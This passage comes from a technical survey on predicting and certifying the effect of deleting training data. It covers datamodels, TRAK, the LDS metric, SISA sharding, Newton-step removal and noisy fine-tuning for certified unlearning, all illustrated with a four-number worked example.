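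Suppose the one-step run on the four numbers starts at θ = 2 or θ = −2 with equal probability. With all the data, it ends at 2 or 0, respectively, and without one of the 4s, it ends at 1.75 or −0.75. The effect of deleting that 4 can be correctly described in several ways. If the actual run started at 2, the deletion would have lowered its result by 0.25. The average result over both starting points falls by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. The distance between the two possible results grows from 2 to 2.5.

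Ilyas and Engstrom use a standard decomposition to show what chance does to a prediction. Let f̂ be the predicted output and f the true one, which varies with the seed. The expected squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

The term (f̂ − E[f])² is the reducible error, which a method can bring down to zero by predicting the average. The other term, the variance of f over seeds, is the irreducible error, which no method that uses only the data can lower. In the example, the best single prediction for the run without the 4 is 0.5, and the irreducible error is 1.25², or about 1.56.

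Fixing the seed removes the irreducible error. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution, and argue that people often want to know about the particular model in front of them. The artist, for example, is asking about a picture that one specific generator made. A perfect fixed-seed method would also give the average, since we could apply it to many seeds and average the predictions. But if we know only that the average falls by 0.5, we can't tell whether a given run would have changed by 0.25 or by 0.75.

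Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue for predicting the whole distribution of retraining results, so that an example counts as influential if its removal changes that distribution. Measures of this change include the difference in means, the difference in variances, and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression problem, the example with the largest Wasserstein effect was not the one with the largest effect on the mean. Its removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the results of retraining far more uncertain, which a comparison of means would not have shown.

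To estimate such effects without retraining, they train several models on the full data and shift each by its predicted response to the deletion. The shifted models are approximate samples from the distribution of retrained models. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the method identified examples whose removal would reduce the variance, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

The distributional view also helps explain why methods do poorly on single deletions. Bae and colleagues (2024) found that the scores of every method they tested dropped sharply when the deletion set contained just one example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard leave-one-out retraining as valid but noisy. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so detecting the change takes many runs. With few runs, even a method that predicts the distribution correctly could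 show almost no correlation with the observed differences.

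## Datamodels and prediction from the training subset

An influence function uses a trained model to estimate what a slightly different training set would have produced. A datamodel summarizes the results of many actual retrainings. Researchers train the model repeatedly on different subsets of the data, record what each version does, and fit a simple formula that predicts the result from the list of examples used. This method requires no derivatives or Hessian and works whether or not training reached a minimum, but the number of training runs makes it difficult.

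### Learning from retrained models

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) treats the task as surrogate modelling, in which a simple function approximates one that is too complicated to study directly. The complicated function here is f, and f(**1**_S) is the result of training on the subset S alone, where **1**_S is the list with ones for the members of S and zeros elsewhere. A datamodel is a function g that estimates f(**1**_S) from **1**_S. Its input shows which examples were present but not what they contain.

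In principle g could have any form. Ilyas and colleagues chose a linear function with an intercept,

g(**1**_S) = β_0 + Σ_{i∈S} β_i,

in which each training example adds a fixed amount to the prediction, whatever else is in the subset. They find the coefficients in five steps:

1. Choose a fraction α and draw m random subsets, each with αn of the n training examples.
2. Train a model on each subset.
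3. Record the measurement φ for each trained model, such as its output on one test image.
4. Choose the coefficients that minimize the average squared error of g over the m subsets plus a penalty, γ Σ|β_i|.
5. Test the result on new subsets that played no part in the fit.

The penalty in the fourth step, known as the L1 penalty or lasso, sets most coefficients to exactly zero. It reflects the expectation that a model's behaviour on one test image depends on only a few of the training images. Without a penalty, a datamodel based on 300,000 trained networks made larger errors on new subsets than one based on 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty.

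Each image needs its own regression, but all the regressions can use the same trained networks. Ilyas and colleagues could therefore fit 60,000 datamodels, one for every training and test image in CIFAR-10, from a single pool of networks.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

In the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 ResNet-9 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The networks were small and the code was fast, so training one took 17 seconds on an A100 processor, and a machine with eight A100s could train 40,000 a day. They also trained 1.5 million networks on 10 percent of the images, 750,000 on 20 percent and 600,000 on 75 percent. Including the networks trained on a second dataset of satellite images, the total was about four million.

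Ilyas and colleagues measured the correct-class margin, which is the network's score for the right class minus its highest score for any wrong one. A positive margin means the network classifies the image correctly. On new random halves of the data, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the true ones, which they estimated by averaging 100 networks per subset. A datamodel therefore predicts the average margin over seeds, not the margin from a single run.

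That correlation pools many test images, some much easier than others, so a formula that ignored the subset and predicted each image's usual margin would do fairly well on it. Ilyas and colleagues report that the relationship also holds within individual images, and they show three examples. The LDS is stricter in this respect because it computes a separate correlation for each image before averaging.

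Ilyas and colleagues also ran a harder test, using deletions that were far from random. For each test image, they removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, chosen by five rules. Some rules picked images that resembled the test image, and others picked the images with the most positive or most negative coefficients. They then retrained and compared the actual change in the margin with the predicted one. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images, even though the remaining training sets contained at least 97 percent of the data and the CIFAR-10 datamodels were fitted using models trained on only half of it.

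The same datamodels also helped find the smallest set of training images whose removal makes a network misclassify a given test image. For about half of the 300 test images, removing some 250 training images was enough. For a fifth of them, fewer than 40 sufficed, while the best competing method gave an estimate of more than 600. Retraining confirmed that the proposed deletion caused the error in over 90 percent of cases. Such searches are a more demanding use of a predictor than random subsets because they target deletions with extreme effects.

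### Answering a deletion request

Once a datamodel has been fitted, predicting the effect of a deletion takes very little computation. The predicted output after deleting a set D is g(**1** − **1**_D), which equals the prediction for the full dataset minus the sum of the coefficients of the examples in D. If D contains 200 images, this means subtracting 200 coefficients, most of which may be zero.

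The precomputation is much further from what Gunn allows, which is roughly the work of training the model once. If each run took 8 GPU-days, as for a minimally usable text-to-image model, 300,000 runs would take more than 6,000 GPU-years. The developer also needs to know φ before fitting the regression. When the artist's picture x turned up, a developer who had kept every network could measure φ on each one and fit a new regression, but this would require storing and running hundreds of thousands of generators.

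A datamodel that fits its training subsets exactly can still make errors on subsets of other sizes. Suppose we fit one to the means of all six pairs from 0, 0, 4 and 4. The pair of 0s has mean 0, the pair of 4s has mean 4, and the four mixed pairs have mean 2. An intercept of 2, with a coefficient of −1 for each 0 and +1 for each 4, reproduces all six means. It also gives the correct mean of 2 for the full dataset. If we remove both 4s, the datamodel correctly predicts 0, but if we remove only one, it predicts 1 when the true mean is 4/3.

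An intercept of 0 with coefficients of 0 and 2 also fits every pair exactly, but it predicts a mean of 4 for the full dataset. Since every subset in the fit has the same size, adding a constant to all the coefficients and lowering the intercept to compensate leaves every fitted value unchanged. Of the solutions that fit equally well, the one with −1 and +1 has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The L1 penalty is the same for both solutions, because the absolute values add up to 4 in each. With 50,000 images, a shift would normally increase the penalty, because most coefficients are zero and any shift would make all of those nonzero.

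We can also fit a datamodel to the four subsets of size three. The smallest-norm solution again has an intercept of 2, but its coefficients are −2/3 and +2/3. The table compares both datamodels with the derivative at full training.

| Deleted | Retrained mean | Datamodel from pairs | Datamodel from triples | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one 4 | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 | 1.5 |
| both 4s | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
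| both 4s and one 0 | 0 | 1 | 4/3 | 1.5 |

Each datamodel is exact for subsets of the size used to fit it. Deleting the first 4 lowers the mean by 2/3, and deleting the second lowers it by another 4/3. The datamodel from pairs assigns an effect of 1 to each deletion, the average of the two true effects, so it overestimates the first but gets the total right. The datamodel from triples assigns 2/3 to each, which is the leave-one-out effect. The derivative, 0.5, is the effect per unit of weight at the start of a deletion. Its error is half that of the datamodel from pairs when one 4 is missing, but it is off by 1 when both are missing. No predictor in the table is accurate for all three deletions.

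The fraction α has a similar role in larger datasets. Ilyas and colleagues use the example of a typical picture of a plane against a blue sky. If each subset keeps nearly all the training data, it always includes enough similar planes that the margin hardly varies. Every plane then gets a coefficient near zero, even if the planes matter greatly as a group. Smaller subsets sometimes lack most of the planes, and the regression then divides the group's effect among its members. Small subsets work poorly for an unusual picture whose margin depends on only a few training images, because those images are nearly always missing. A developer therefore has to choose α with a likely deletion in mind, or fit several datamodels.

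Even a small α doesn't cover the artist's case directly, because a random subset with 10 percent of the data leaves out all 200 pictures only about once in 1.4 billion draws. Predicting the effect of such a deletion therefore assumes that the pictures' separate effects add up. The tests with up to 1,280 chosen images suggest that this assumption can work well for image classifiers, though in 2022 Ilyas and colleagues considered it an open question why a linear formula captures so much of neural network training.

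### TRAK

Park and colleagues describe datamodels as a kind of oracle for data attribution, because their predictions are accurate but often require too much computation to be practical. Fitting them may require training tens or hundreds of thousands of models. TRAK, short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, avoids most of this training by replacing the network with a simpler model for which a formula gives the approximate effect of a deletion.

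Let h(z; θ) be the network's output on an example z, and let θ* be the parameters after training. TRAK replaces h with its tangent at θ*,

h(z; θ) ≈ h(z; θ*) + ∇h(z; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*),

which is a linear function of the parameters. The choice of output matters here. If p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, Park and colleagues use h = log(p/(1 − p)). The usual classification loss, −log p, then equals log(1 + e^(−h)), which is also the loss in logistic regression. So the linearized network is a logistic regression in which the gradient ∇h(z_i; θ*) takes the place of the input for training example i.

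These gradients have one entry for each network parameter, so each may have millions or billions of entries. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it, to 20,480 numbers for ResNet-9 and 4,096 for BERT in the tests by Vary and colleagues. The attribution formula depends only on inner products, and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a projection approximately preserves them with high probability.

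Write g_i for the shortened gradient of training example i, g_z for that of the test example, and G for the matrix whose rows are the g_i. The score of example i is

τ_i = g_zᵀ(GᵀG)⁻¹g_i(1 − p_i).

The factor 1 − p_i is large if the network still gets example i wrong, in which case the example still pulls strongly on the parameters. The matrix (GᵀG)⁻¹ replaces the inverse Hessian and converts this pull into a change in the parameters. The standard formula for logistic regression also includes a factor in GᵀG that depends on the predicted probabilities, and it divides by one minus the leverage, the correction that made the single deletion exact in the example with four numbers. Park and colleagues left out both the factor and the division because they had little effect on the estimates.

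TRAK reduces noise in two further steps. It computes its scores from several networks, each trained on a different random subset, and averages the terms. It then shrinks all the scores towards zero, setting the smallest to exactly zero, because datamodels had shown that most training images have little effect on a given prediction. The amount of shrinkage is the one that gives the highest LDS on a set of trained models.

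TRAK thus combines influence functions with datamodels. Park and colleagues note that the score from a single network can also be derived as an influence function with the Gauss–Newton approximation to the Hessian. The averaging over subsets, the sparsity and the test against retrained models come from datamodels. In their experiments, TRAK reached an LDS comparable to that of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. Among the other methods they compared with datamodels, only TRAK produced scores that correlated with the datamodel coefficients.

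For the data deletion problem, TRAK's main advantage over datamodels is that φ can be chosen later. A developer can store the shortened gradients and the inverse matrix, and then needs to compute only the gradient of each new measurement in each of the networks. This is much closer to the order of events in the artist's case, but TRAK's predictions are less reliable than the comparison with datamodels suggests.

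Recent tests put methods of this kind well behind exact differentiation. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library for data attribution and compares four of its methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Over 50 test items and 400 retrained models, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.983, SOURCE 0.387 and EK-FAC 0.257. TrackStar, an influence-function method that compresses gradients by random projection much as TRAK does, scored 0.184, which Quirke and colleagues consider consistent with the loss from compression. They generally recommend the method closest to full differentiation that a user's computing resources allow, but stored gradients when there are many queries. At present, a developer who needs to answer unforeseen queries with little computation has to accept a large drop in accuracy.

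### Choosing training data

Datamodels can also help choose training data. Language model developers usually filter web text for passages that look good, for example because they resemble Wikipedia. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) instead uses a linear datamodel to predict a trained model's loss on a set of target tasks, and selects the k candidates that minimize the predicted loss.

Because the objective is linear, it can be minimized by sorting the candidates. Engstrom and colleagues fit a datamodel to each target example, average each candidate's coefficients over all targets, and keep the k candidates with the lowest averages. They estimate the coefficients with a version of TRAK, using four language models with 125 million parameters each. The candidates are about 217 million passages from C4, a standard collection of web text.

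To improve general ability, they chose three target tasks: predicting the last word of a passage, reading comprehension, and Jeopardy questions. They then trained larger models on the selected text and evaluated them on 15 benchmarks. A model with 1.3 billion parameters matched, on average, a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained with twice as much computation on randomly chosen text. None of the established selection methods they tested beat random choice.

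The gains were largest on tasks similar to the targets. Accuracy on a benchmark of questions about news articles rose from 7.5 to 15.6 percent, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from 44.9 to 42.3 percent. Much of the selected text was not what a person would have picked. The text selected for reading comprehension included an advertisement containing a question, and the text selected for some other targets often looked like nonsense.

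This is good evidence that the coefficients identify useful training data, but weak evidence that the predicted losses are accurate. In the example with four numbers, let φ be the squared distance between the mean and a target of 4. The true losses are 16 for the pair of 0s, 4 for each mixed pair and 0 for the pair of 4s. The best linear fit predicts about 13.3, 5.3 and −2.7. The last prediction is impossible because a squared distance can't be negative. The fit still ranks the pair of 4s first and would select it, but it would fail as a scheme for data deletion because its predictions are too inaccurate.

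A linear objective also can't account for repetition. If a passage has a very low coefficient, an exact copy should have the same coefficient, and sorting by coefficient will keep both even though the second may add nothing. Engstrom and colleagues note that their framework allows any datamodel that one can optimize over, but a nonlinear one would require the search that the linear form avoids.

### Estimating the LDS from fewer retrainings

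All these comparisons depend on retrained models. To find out how few would be enough, Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 ResNet-9 networks, 8,000 BERT models and 8,000 GPT-2 models, each on a random half of its dataset. They then drew small samples of these models and checked how well they could recover the LDS from them.

Adding more training runs per subset reduces the error from randomness in training, but slowly. For ResNet-9, the score is still about 8 percent too low with 20 runs per subset. Vary and colleagues instead use the differences between runs on the same subset to estimate the variance caused by this randomness, then subtract its contribution.

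For example, suppose each subset has two runs, results from runs on the same subset have a variance of 3.4, and the two-run averages have a variance of 2.7 across subsets. Averaging two runs halves the variance between runs to 1.7, so differences between subsets account for the remaining 1.0. The observed correlation is too small by a factor of √2.7, and correcting it raises a measured 0.30 to 0.49. With this correction, the bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of training runs, compared with the cube root for plain averaging. If the bounds are tight, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs with the correction and 1,000 times as many without it.

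The number of subsets causes a separate bias, because a rank correlation from a small sample is too low on average. If ρ is the true Spearman correlation and τ is Kendall's correlation, which compares the order of the items in each pair, then the expected result with M subsets is

((M − 2)ρ + 3τ) / (M + 1).

For normally distributed outputs with a true ρ of 0.5, this gives about 0.41 with four subsets and 0.49 with 32. Averaging over thousands of test images removes random error but not this bias. One can estimate τ from the same data and then solve for ρ. On ResNet-9, the corrected score from 32 subsets was as accurate as the ordinary score from 96, and four subsets were enough for a typical error of 3.2 percent.

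Attribution scores also vary with the network used to compute them, so researchers average them over several networks. Vary and colleagues show that two networks are usually enough to forecast the LDS of a larger ensemble. Their forecasts were within 0.008 of the measured LDS on ResNet-9 and BERT, although the single-network version of TRAK, whose scores are noisier, needed five networks on ResNet-9.

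The corrections for noise assume that predicted and true outputs follow a joint normal distribution. The BERT and GPT-2 results depart somewhat from that assumption, but across 220 settings the average discrepancy in the resulting scores stayed below 0.006. The savings apply to random halves of the data, and the corrected LDS still compares only rankings.

The LDS also tests only predictions made by summing contributions. Heidari and colleagues, who fit nonlinear datamodels to groups of training examples, show that it can fail to recognize a good datamodel. To compute the LDS, they have to reduce the datamodel to one number per group, the group's average contribution over all the orders in which the groups could be added. If these averages are all equal, their sum is the same for every subset of a given size, and the LDS is undefined even if the datamodel is exact. In a task with twelve groups,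 their datamodel's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.164 with the outputs of the retrained models, but its LDS was only 0.031. They therefore also measure the error of the direct predictions and of the predicted effects of removing groups, which is closer to what a data deletion scheme has to get right.

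## Machine unlearning and the model that retraining would give

Machine unlearning has to produce a model, whereas influence functions and datamodels produce numbers, such as the loss a retrained model would have on one test image. An unlearning algorithm U takes the trained model, the training data and the deletion set D, and returns new parameters to replace the old ones.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

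Exact unlearning is the standard that Ginart and colleagues applied to k-means clustering: the output of U must have the same probability distribution as the retrained model. For every set O of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ O] = Pr[A(**1** − **1**_D) ∈ O].

The probabilities range over the random choices in training and unlearning, which Gunn holds fixed in his definition of data deletion.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. Let R be a reference model, the output of some procedure that never has access to D. In the definition that Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, adopt, U is an (ε, δ)-unlearning algorithm if, for every D and O,

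Pr[U ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ O] + δ and Pr[R ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ O] + δ.

The inequalities come from differential privacy, a standard that limits what a published result can reveal about any one person's data. The ε here measures how easily one could distinguish U's output from R. It is unrelated to the prediction error ε of a data deletion scheme.

Suppose an observer receives a model and considers it equally likely to be R or the output of U. If δ is 0, inspecting the model can move the odds to at most e^ε to 1. With ε = 0.1, the observer can never be more than 52.5 percent sure which one it is, and with ε = 1 the limit is 73 percent. Also with ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of reference models can flag at most about 14 percent of unlearned ones. The parameter δ is a small extra probability for which these limits need not hold, and researchers often set it to 10⁻⁵ in experiments.

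The limits apply whatever else the observer knows. In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) point out that the usual definition protects even against an attacker who has recovered all the remaining training data, and they consider this stricter than many applications need.

A method without randomness satisfies the definition only if it returns exactly what retraining would. If U always returns 0.001 for the four numbers and retraining always gives 0, the observer can tell them apart with certainty, and no value of ε satisfies the definition. Approximate methods therefore add noise.

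The definition also allows different choices of R. R can be the retrained model itself, but Koloskova and colleagues mostly use the output of U when it is applied to the retrained model with nothing to delete. An algorithm that always returns a model full of zeros meets this second version perfectly, because its output is the same in both cases. A certificate of unlearning therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is still any good. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Koloskova and colleagues, explains that "certified" means closeness to the reference distribution, which is different from passing a particular empirical audit.

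### Subtracting from stored totals

Cao and Yang proposed machine unlearning in 2015, for algorithms that use the training data only through sums. To delete an example, the developer subtracts its terms from the stored sums and recomputes the model. With the four numbers, removing both 4s from the stored sum and count in this way gave exactly 0.

Linear regression works the same way. If example i has inputs x_i and target y_i, the fitted parameters are

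θ = (Σ x_ix_iᵀ)⁻¹ Σ x_iy_i.

Deletion requires storing only the two sums, whose size depends on the number of input variables, not the number of examples. To delete an example, one subtracts its term from each sum and solves one linear system.

Each step of gradient descent also uses a sum over examples, but its terms depend on the current parameters. Suppose a run starts at θ = 0 with steps of size 1/16. The first gradient is −16, of which one 4 contributes −8. Subtracting that contribution and repeating the step gives θ = 0.5, which matches retraining. The second stored gradient, −8, was computed at θ = 1, a value that θ never takes in the run without the 4. Subtracting the 4's share of −6 leaves −2 and moves θ to 0.625, but retraining gives 0.8125. The same error occurs in TracIn. To correct the second step, the gradients of all the remaining examples must be recomputed at the new point,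 which is retraining.

### Retraining one shard

Another way to make deletion exact is to limit how far each example's effect can spread. Bourtoule and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, propose a method they call SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It divides the training data into disjoint shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of information between the models. The system answers a query by combining the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. After a deletion, the developer retrains from scratch only the models whose shards contain members of D.

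With 20 equal shards, deleting one example means retraining on a twentieth of the data. Slicing saves a little more work. The developer divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training set one at a time, and stores the parameters before each addition, so that retraining can resume from just before the slice with the deleted example. If the time for each stage is proportional to the data it uses, four slices reduce the average work to 75 percent of retraining on the whole shard. More slices reduce it further, but never below two thirds, and each slice requires another stored copy of the parameters.

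The savings in retraining shrink quickly as deletions get larger. If the artist's 200 pictures are spread at random over 20 shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is about 1 in 28,000, so the developer will almost certainly have to retrain on every shard. Putting all the pictures in one shard would avoid this, but the developer would have to know in advance which examples people will ask to delete together.

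SISA is exact only relative to its own training procedure. Suppose the four numbers are split into two shards, each holding one 0 and one 4, and the system averages the shard means. It returns 2 on the full data. After one 4 is deleted, the shard means are 0 and 2, and the system returns 1. If the shards are instead {0, 0} and {4, 4}, the same deletion leaves the means at 0 and 4, and the system still returns 2. Both answers are correct for SISA, because training it on the remaining data with the same shards would give the same results, but neither matches the 4/3 that ordinary retraining gives.

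Combining the separate models' answers is also harder outside classification because there are no class labels to vote on. In experiments reported in *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023), the researchers added up the models' results to answer database queries for counts and sums. For synthetic data, they generated records from each model and pooled them. Images from separate generators could be pooled in the same way, but each image would come from a model trained on only a fraction of the data.

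### A Newton step and noise

A model can also be trained on all the data as usual, without shards, and corrected after a deletion. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) develops such a correction for linear models with a strongly convex loss, the setting in which the influence function formula is also reliable.

Let θ* be the trained parameters. The gradient of the full training loss is zero there, so the gradient of the loss on the remaining data is −Σ_{j∈D} ∇ℓ_j(θ*). Newton's method jumps to the minimum of the parabola that best fits a function at the current point, by dividing the gradient by the curvature. Applied once to the loss on the remaining data, it gives

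θ⁻ = θ* + H_{−D}⁻¹ Σ_{j∈D} ∇ℓ_j(θ*),

where H_{−D} is the Hessian of the remaining examples. The only difference from the influence function estimate is the Hessian, which there includes the deleted examples as well.

In the four-number example, the two 4s have a combined gradient of −8 at θ = 2. The Hessian of the two remaining 0s is 4, so the Newton step gives 2 − 8/4 = 0, the correct mean. The influence function divides by the full Hessian of 8 and gives 1. For a single deletion, the Newton step divides −4 by 6 and gives the correct 4/3, as the leverage correction did. The leverage correction was wrong for two deletions because it handled each 4 separately, whereas H_{−D} leaves out the curvature of both together. But H_{−D} is different for every deletion set, so the developer can't invert it once and reuse it. Guo and colleagues note that forming and inverting this matrix accounts for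 most of the computation.

The Newton step is exact here because squared loss is a parabola. Suppose the loss on example x were (θ − x)⁴ instead. Training on all four numbers would still give 2, and training on the two 0s would still give 0, but the Newton step from 2 would only reach 4/3. Anyone who knows the remaining data could compute the gradient of their loss at 4/3 and get about 19, where a retrained model would give zero. The positive sign shows that θ is too high for a dataset of 0s, so the deleted examples must have been larger. Guo and colleagues don't regard a close approximation as sufficient because a nonzero gradient reveals information about what the developer removed.

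To mask the gradient left over after a deletion, the developer can add a random linear term, bᵀθ, to the loss before training. The gradient of the original loss at a retrained model is then −b, which is random, so an observer can't tell a small leftover gradient from the noise. The values of ε and δ depend on the size of the leftover gradient and the distribution of b. In the squared-loss example with b = 0.8, training gives 1.9 instead of 2, and deleting both 4s gives −0.2, exactly the result of retraining with the same b. More noise gives a better guarantee but a worse model. The gradients left by successive deletions can also add up, so the developer eventually has to retrain.

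*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) presents this method as an application of influence functions, which is accurate for the Newton step. But that step only gives an estimate. The guarantee also requires the noise and the bound on the leftover gradient, which influence functions don't provide.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable even when the model is only a mean. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) contains a lower bound based on different datasets that become identical after deletion. For example, the datasets 0, 0, 4, 4 and 0, 0, −4, −4 have means of 2 and −2, but deleting the nonzero numbers leaves two 0s in both cases. An unlearning algorithm must then return nearly the same distribution of answers for both, so its answers can't be close to 2 for one population and close to −2 for the other. The bound also uses the fact that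 in higher dimensions the deleted examples could have pointed in many more directions.

### Noisy fine-tuning of neural networks

A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the Newton argument doesn't apply. According to Koloskova and colleagues, earlier guarantees for nonconvex models required smooth losses, and most also required a known bound on how fast the gradient can change, which is rarely available for a large network. Their own method makes no assumption about the loss or the original training algorithm. It works in three stages:

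1. Shrink the trained parameters, if necessary, so that their norm is at most C₀.
2. Take T gradient steps of size γ on the remaining data, limiting each gradient to norm C₁ and adding Gaussian noise after each step.
3. Continue with ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data, without noise.

To see why this hides D, compare a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from the retrained model. After the first stage, the two are at most 2C₀ apart. The limit on the gradients means that each step can push them apart by at most another 2γC₁. The noise has to cover this total distance, and without regularization a sufficient variance per step is

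σ² = 9 log(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

The third stage can't undo the guarantee, because it uses only the remaining data.

The simplest alternative is to add all the noise at once, which Koloskova and colleagues call output perturbation. For the mean of the four numbers with C₀ = 2, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 19, which would hide a mean of 2. Spreading the noise over many steps makes each addition much smaller but doesn't reduce the total. At the number of steps that minimizes the noise per step, the variances add up to more than four times the variance of the noise added all at once. Spreading it out seems to help because the gradient steps can correct some of the error along the way.

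Koloskova and colleagues tested this on a network with about 20,000 parameters, deleting a random tenth of CIFAR-10 with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows how many epochs each method needed to reach a given accuracy.

| Accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

The noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero, but within about one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning the model overtook one retrained from scratch. The table shows savings over retraining of 23 to 44 percent. The savings are smallest at the highest target, 50 percent accuracy, which matters because that is still low for CIFAR-10.

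In a second experiment, Koloskova and colleagues kept a ResNet-18 already trained on public images and applied unlearning only to a small network on top of it. They reached 85 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10 percent faster than retraining, and 60 percent on the harder CIFAR-100 in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. Training with differential privacy from the start, so that later deletions need no further computation, never passed 20 percent on CIFAR-100 within 50 epochs, even with a far weaker guarantee of ε = 50. The researchers acknowledge that the noise does more damage as the number of parameters grows, so large models are likely to be difficult.

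Random deletions may also be the easy case. Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, found that unlearning can take longer than retraining when the deleted data differ strongly from the rest, even if only one example is deleted. For example, adding a stray 1,000 to the four numbers raises their mean from 2 to 201.6. After its deletion, gradient descent has to move from 201.6 back to 2, much further than if it started again from 0.

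### Certification for every training algorithm

Post hoc methods start from a finished model and don't depend on how it was trained. Gradient ascent on the deleted examples, a common technique for deep networks, is one of them. These methods are convenient because a developer can apply them to any existing model. But Gunn proves that a post hoc method whose guarantee holds for every training algorithm can't make material use of the trained model.

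His Proposition 5 compares two datasets, so it helps to write A(S) for the model that A produces from dataset S, and U(A(S), S, D) for the result of unlearning D. Let ≈ stand for any standard of indistinguishability, such as the (ε, δ) inequalities. U is certified for A if some procedure Ā, which sees only the remaining data, satisfies

U(A(S), S, D) ≈ Ā(S \ D)

for all S and D. Suppose U is certified for every training algorithm. Choose any A, any S and any example x* that is not in S. Let ⊥ be a blank model, for instance one with every parameter set to zero. Then the proposition states that

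U(A(S), S, D) ≈₂ U(⊥, S ∪ {x*}, D ∪ {x*}),

where ≈₂ means that ≈ has been applied twice. On the left, U receives the trained model. On the right, it receives a blank one, and the result is nearly the same.

The proof uses a training algorithm B that returns the blank model if x* is in the training data and otherwise does what A does. Since U is certified for every algorithm, it is certified for B, with some reference procedure B̄.

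- Train B on S and delete D. Since x* is not in S, B returns A(S), so U(A(S), S, D) ≈ B̄(S \ D).
- Train B on S together with x*, and delete D together with x*. This time B returns the blank model. The remaining data are again S \ D, so U(⊥, S ∪ {x*}, D ∪ {x*}) ≈ B̄(S \ D).

Both outputs are close to the same reference, so they are close to each other. Gunn concludes that no such method can do better than retraining, because it could achieve the same results without the trained model.

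The proposition covers the method of Koloskova and colleagues, since their guarantee places no restriction on A. To reconcile this with the epochs they saved, Gunn argues that their kind of guarantee comes without a proof that the result is accurate, and that where the guarantee applies, such methods are essentially "re-training in disguise." The size of ε also matters, because applying the (ε, δ) inequalities twice gives a factor of e^{2ε}, which is about 7.4 for ε = 1. If fine-tuning from the trained model always reaches 50 percent accuracy in 23 epochs, the proposition implies only that the same procedure would do so from a blank model at least 13.5 percent of the time. The trained model could therefore have helped in these experiments. With ε = 0.1 the figure would be about 82 percent, leaving little room for the trained model to help. A direct test would run the same noisy fine-tuning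 from a blank model and compare the learning curves.

The proposition doesn't restrict methods with a guarantee for one particular algorithm, because their proofs can exclude B. For example, an unlearner for the mean can multiply the old mean by the number of examples, subtract the sum of D and divide by the number of examples left. For the four numbers, it computes (4 · 2 − 8)/2 = 0, using only the trained model, the count and D. Now suppose x* is 10 and the unlearner receives a blank model of 0 instead of the mean of 0, 0, 4, 4 and 10. Deleting 4, 4 and 10 then gives (5 · 0 − 18)/2 = −9, although the remaining numbers have mean 0. The unlearner fails for B, so it has no certificate covering every algorithm, and it does depend on the trained model to save work.

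The same applies to Guo and colleagues' Newton step, because its derivation relies on the gradient being zero at the trained parameters. SISA changes how training works, so it is not a post hoc method. The remaining question for deep learning is which properties of real training algorithms would allow both a guarantee and less computation than retraining. Minimizing a strongly convex loss is a usable property, but neural network training doesn't have it. Proposition 5 shows that assuming only that the model came from some training algorithm is too weak.

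### How much the developer has to store

The mean needs only two stored numbers, however large the dataset, but *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows that other simple models often need much more. In this setting, the developer discards the training data after learning and keeps only some auxiliary information. A deletion request supplies the examples in D, and the algorithm must answer using only these and the auxiliary information. Keeping the whole dataset as auxiliary information always works, so the question is when storing less is enough.

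An especially simple task is deciding whether any classifier of a given type labels all the remaining examples correctly. Suppose the examples are points on a line with labels 0 and 1, and a classifier picks a cutoff and labels everything above it 1. A suitable cutoff exists if the largest point labelled 0 is below the smallest point labelled 1. Storing these two points is enough if examples are only ever added. If people can also delete examples, they may remove the largest point labelled 0, and then the second largest takes its place, then the third, and so on. Any point may eventually matter, so the storage has to grow in proportion to the number of examples.

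*Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi et al., 2023) proves a similar bound by encoding a message in the training data. The proof uses classifiers that each assign label 1 to a single point and 0 to all others. To encode m bits, the dataset contains m distinct points labelled 0, with one copy of point i if bit i is 0 and two copies if it is 1. One other point never appears in the dataset.

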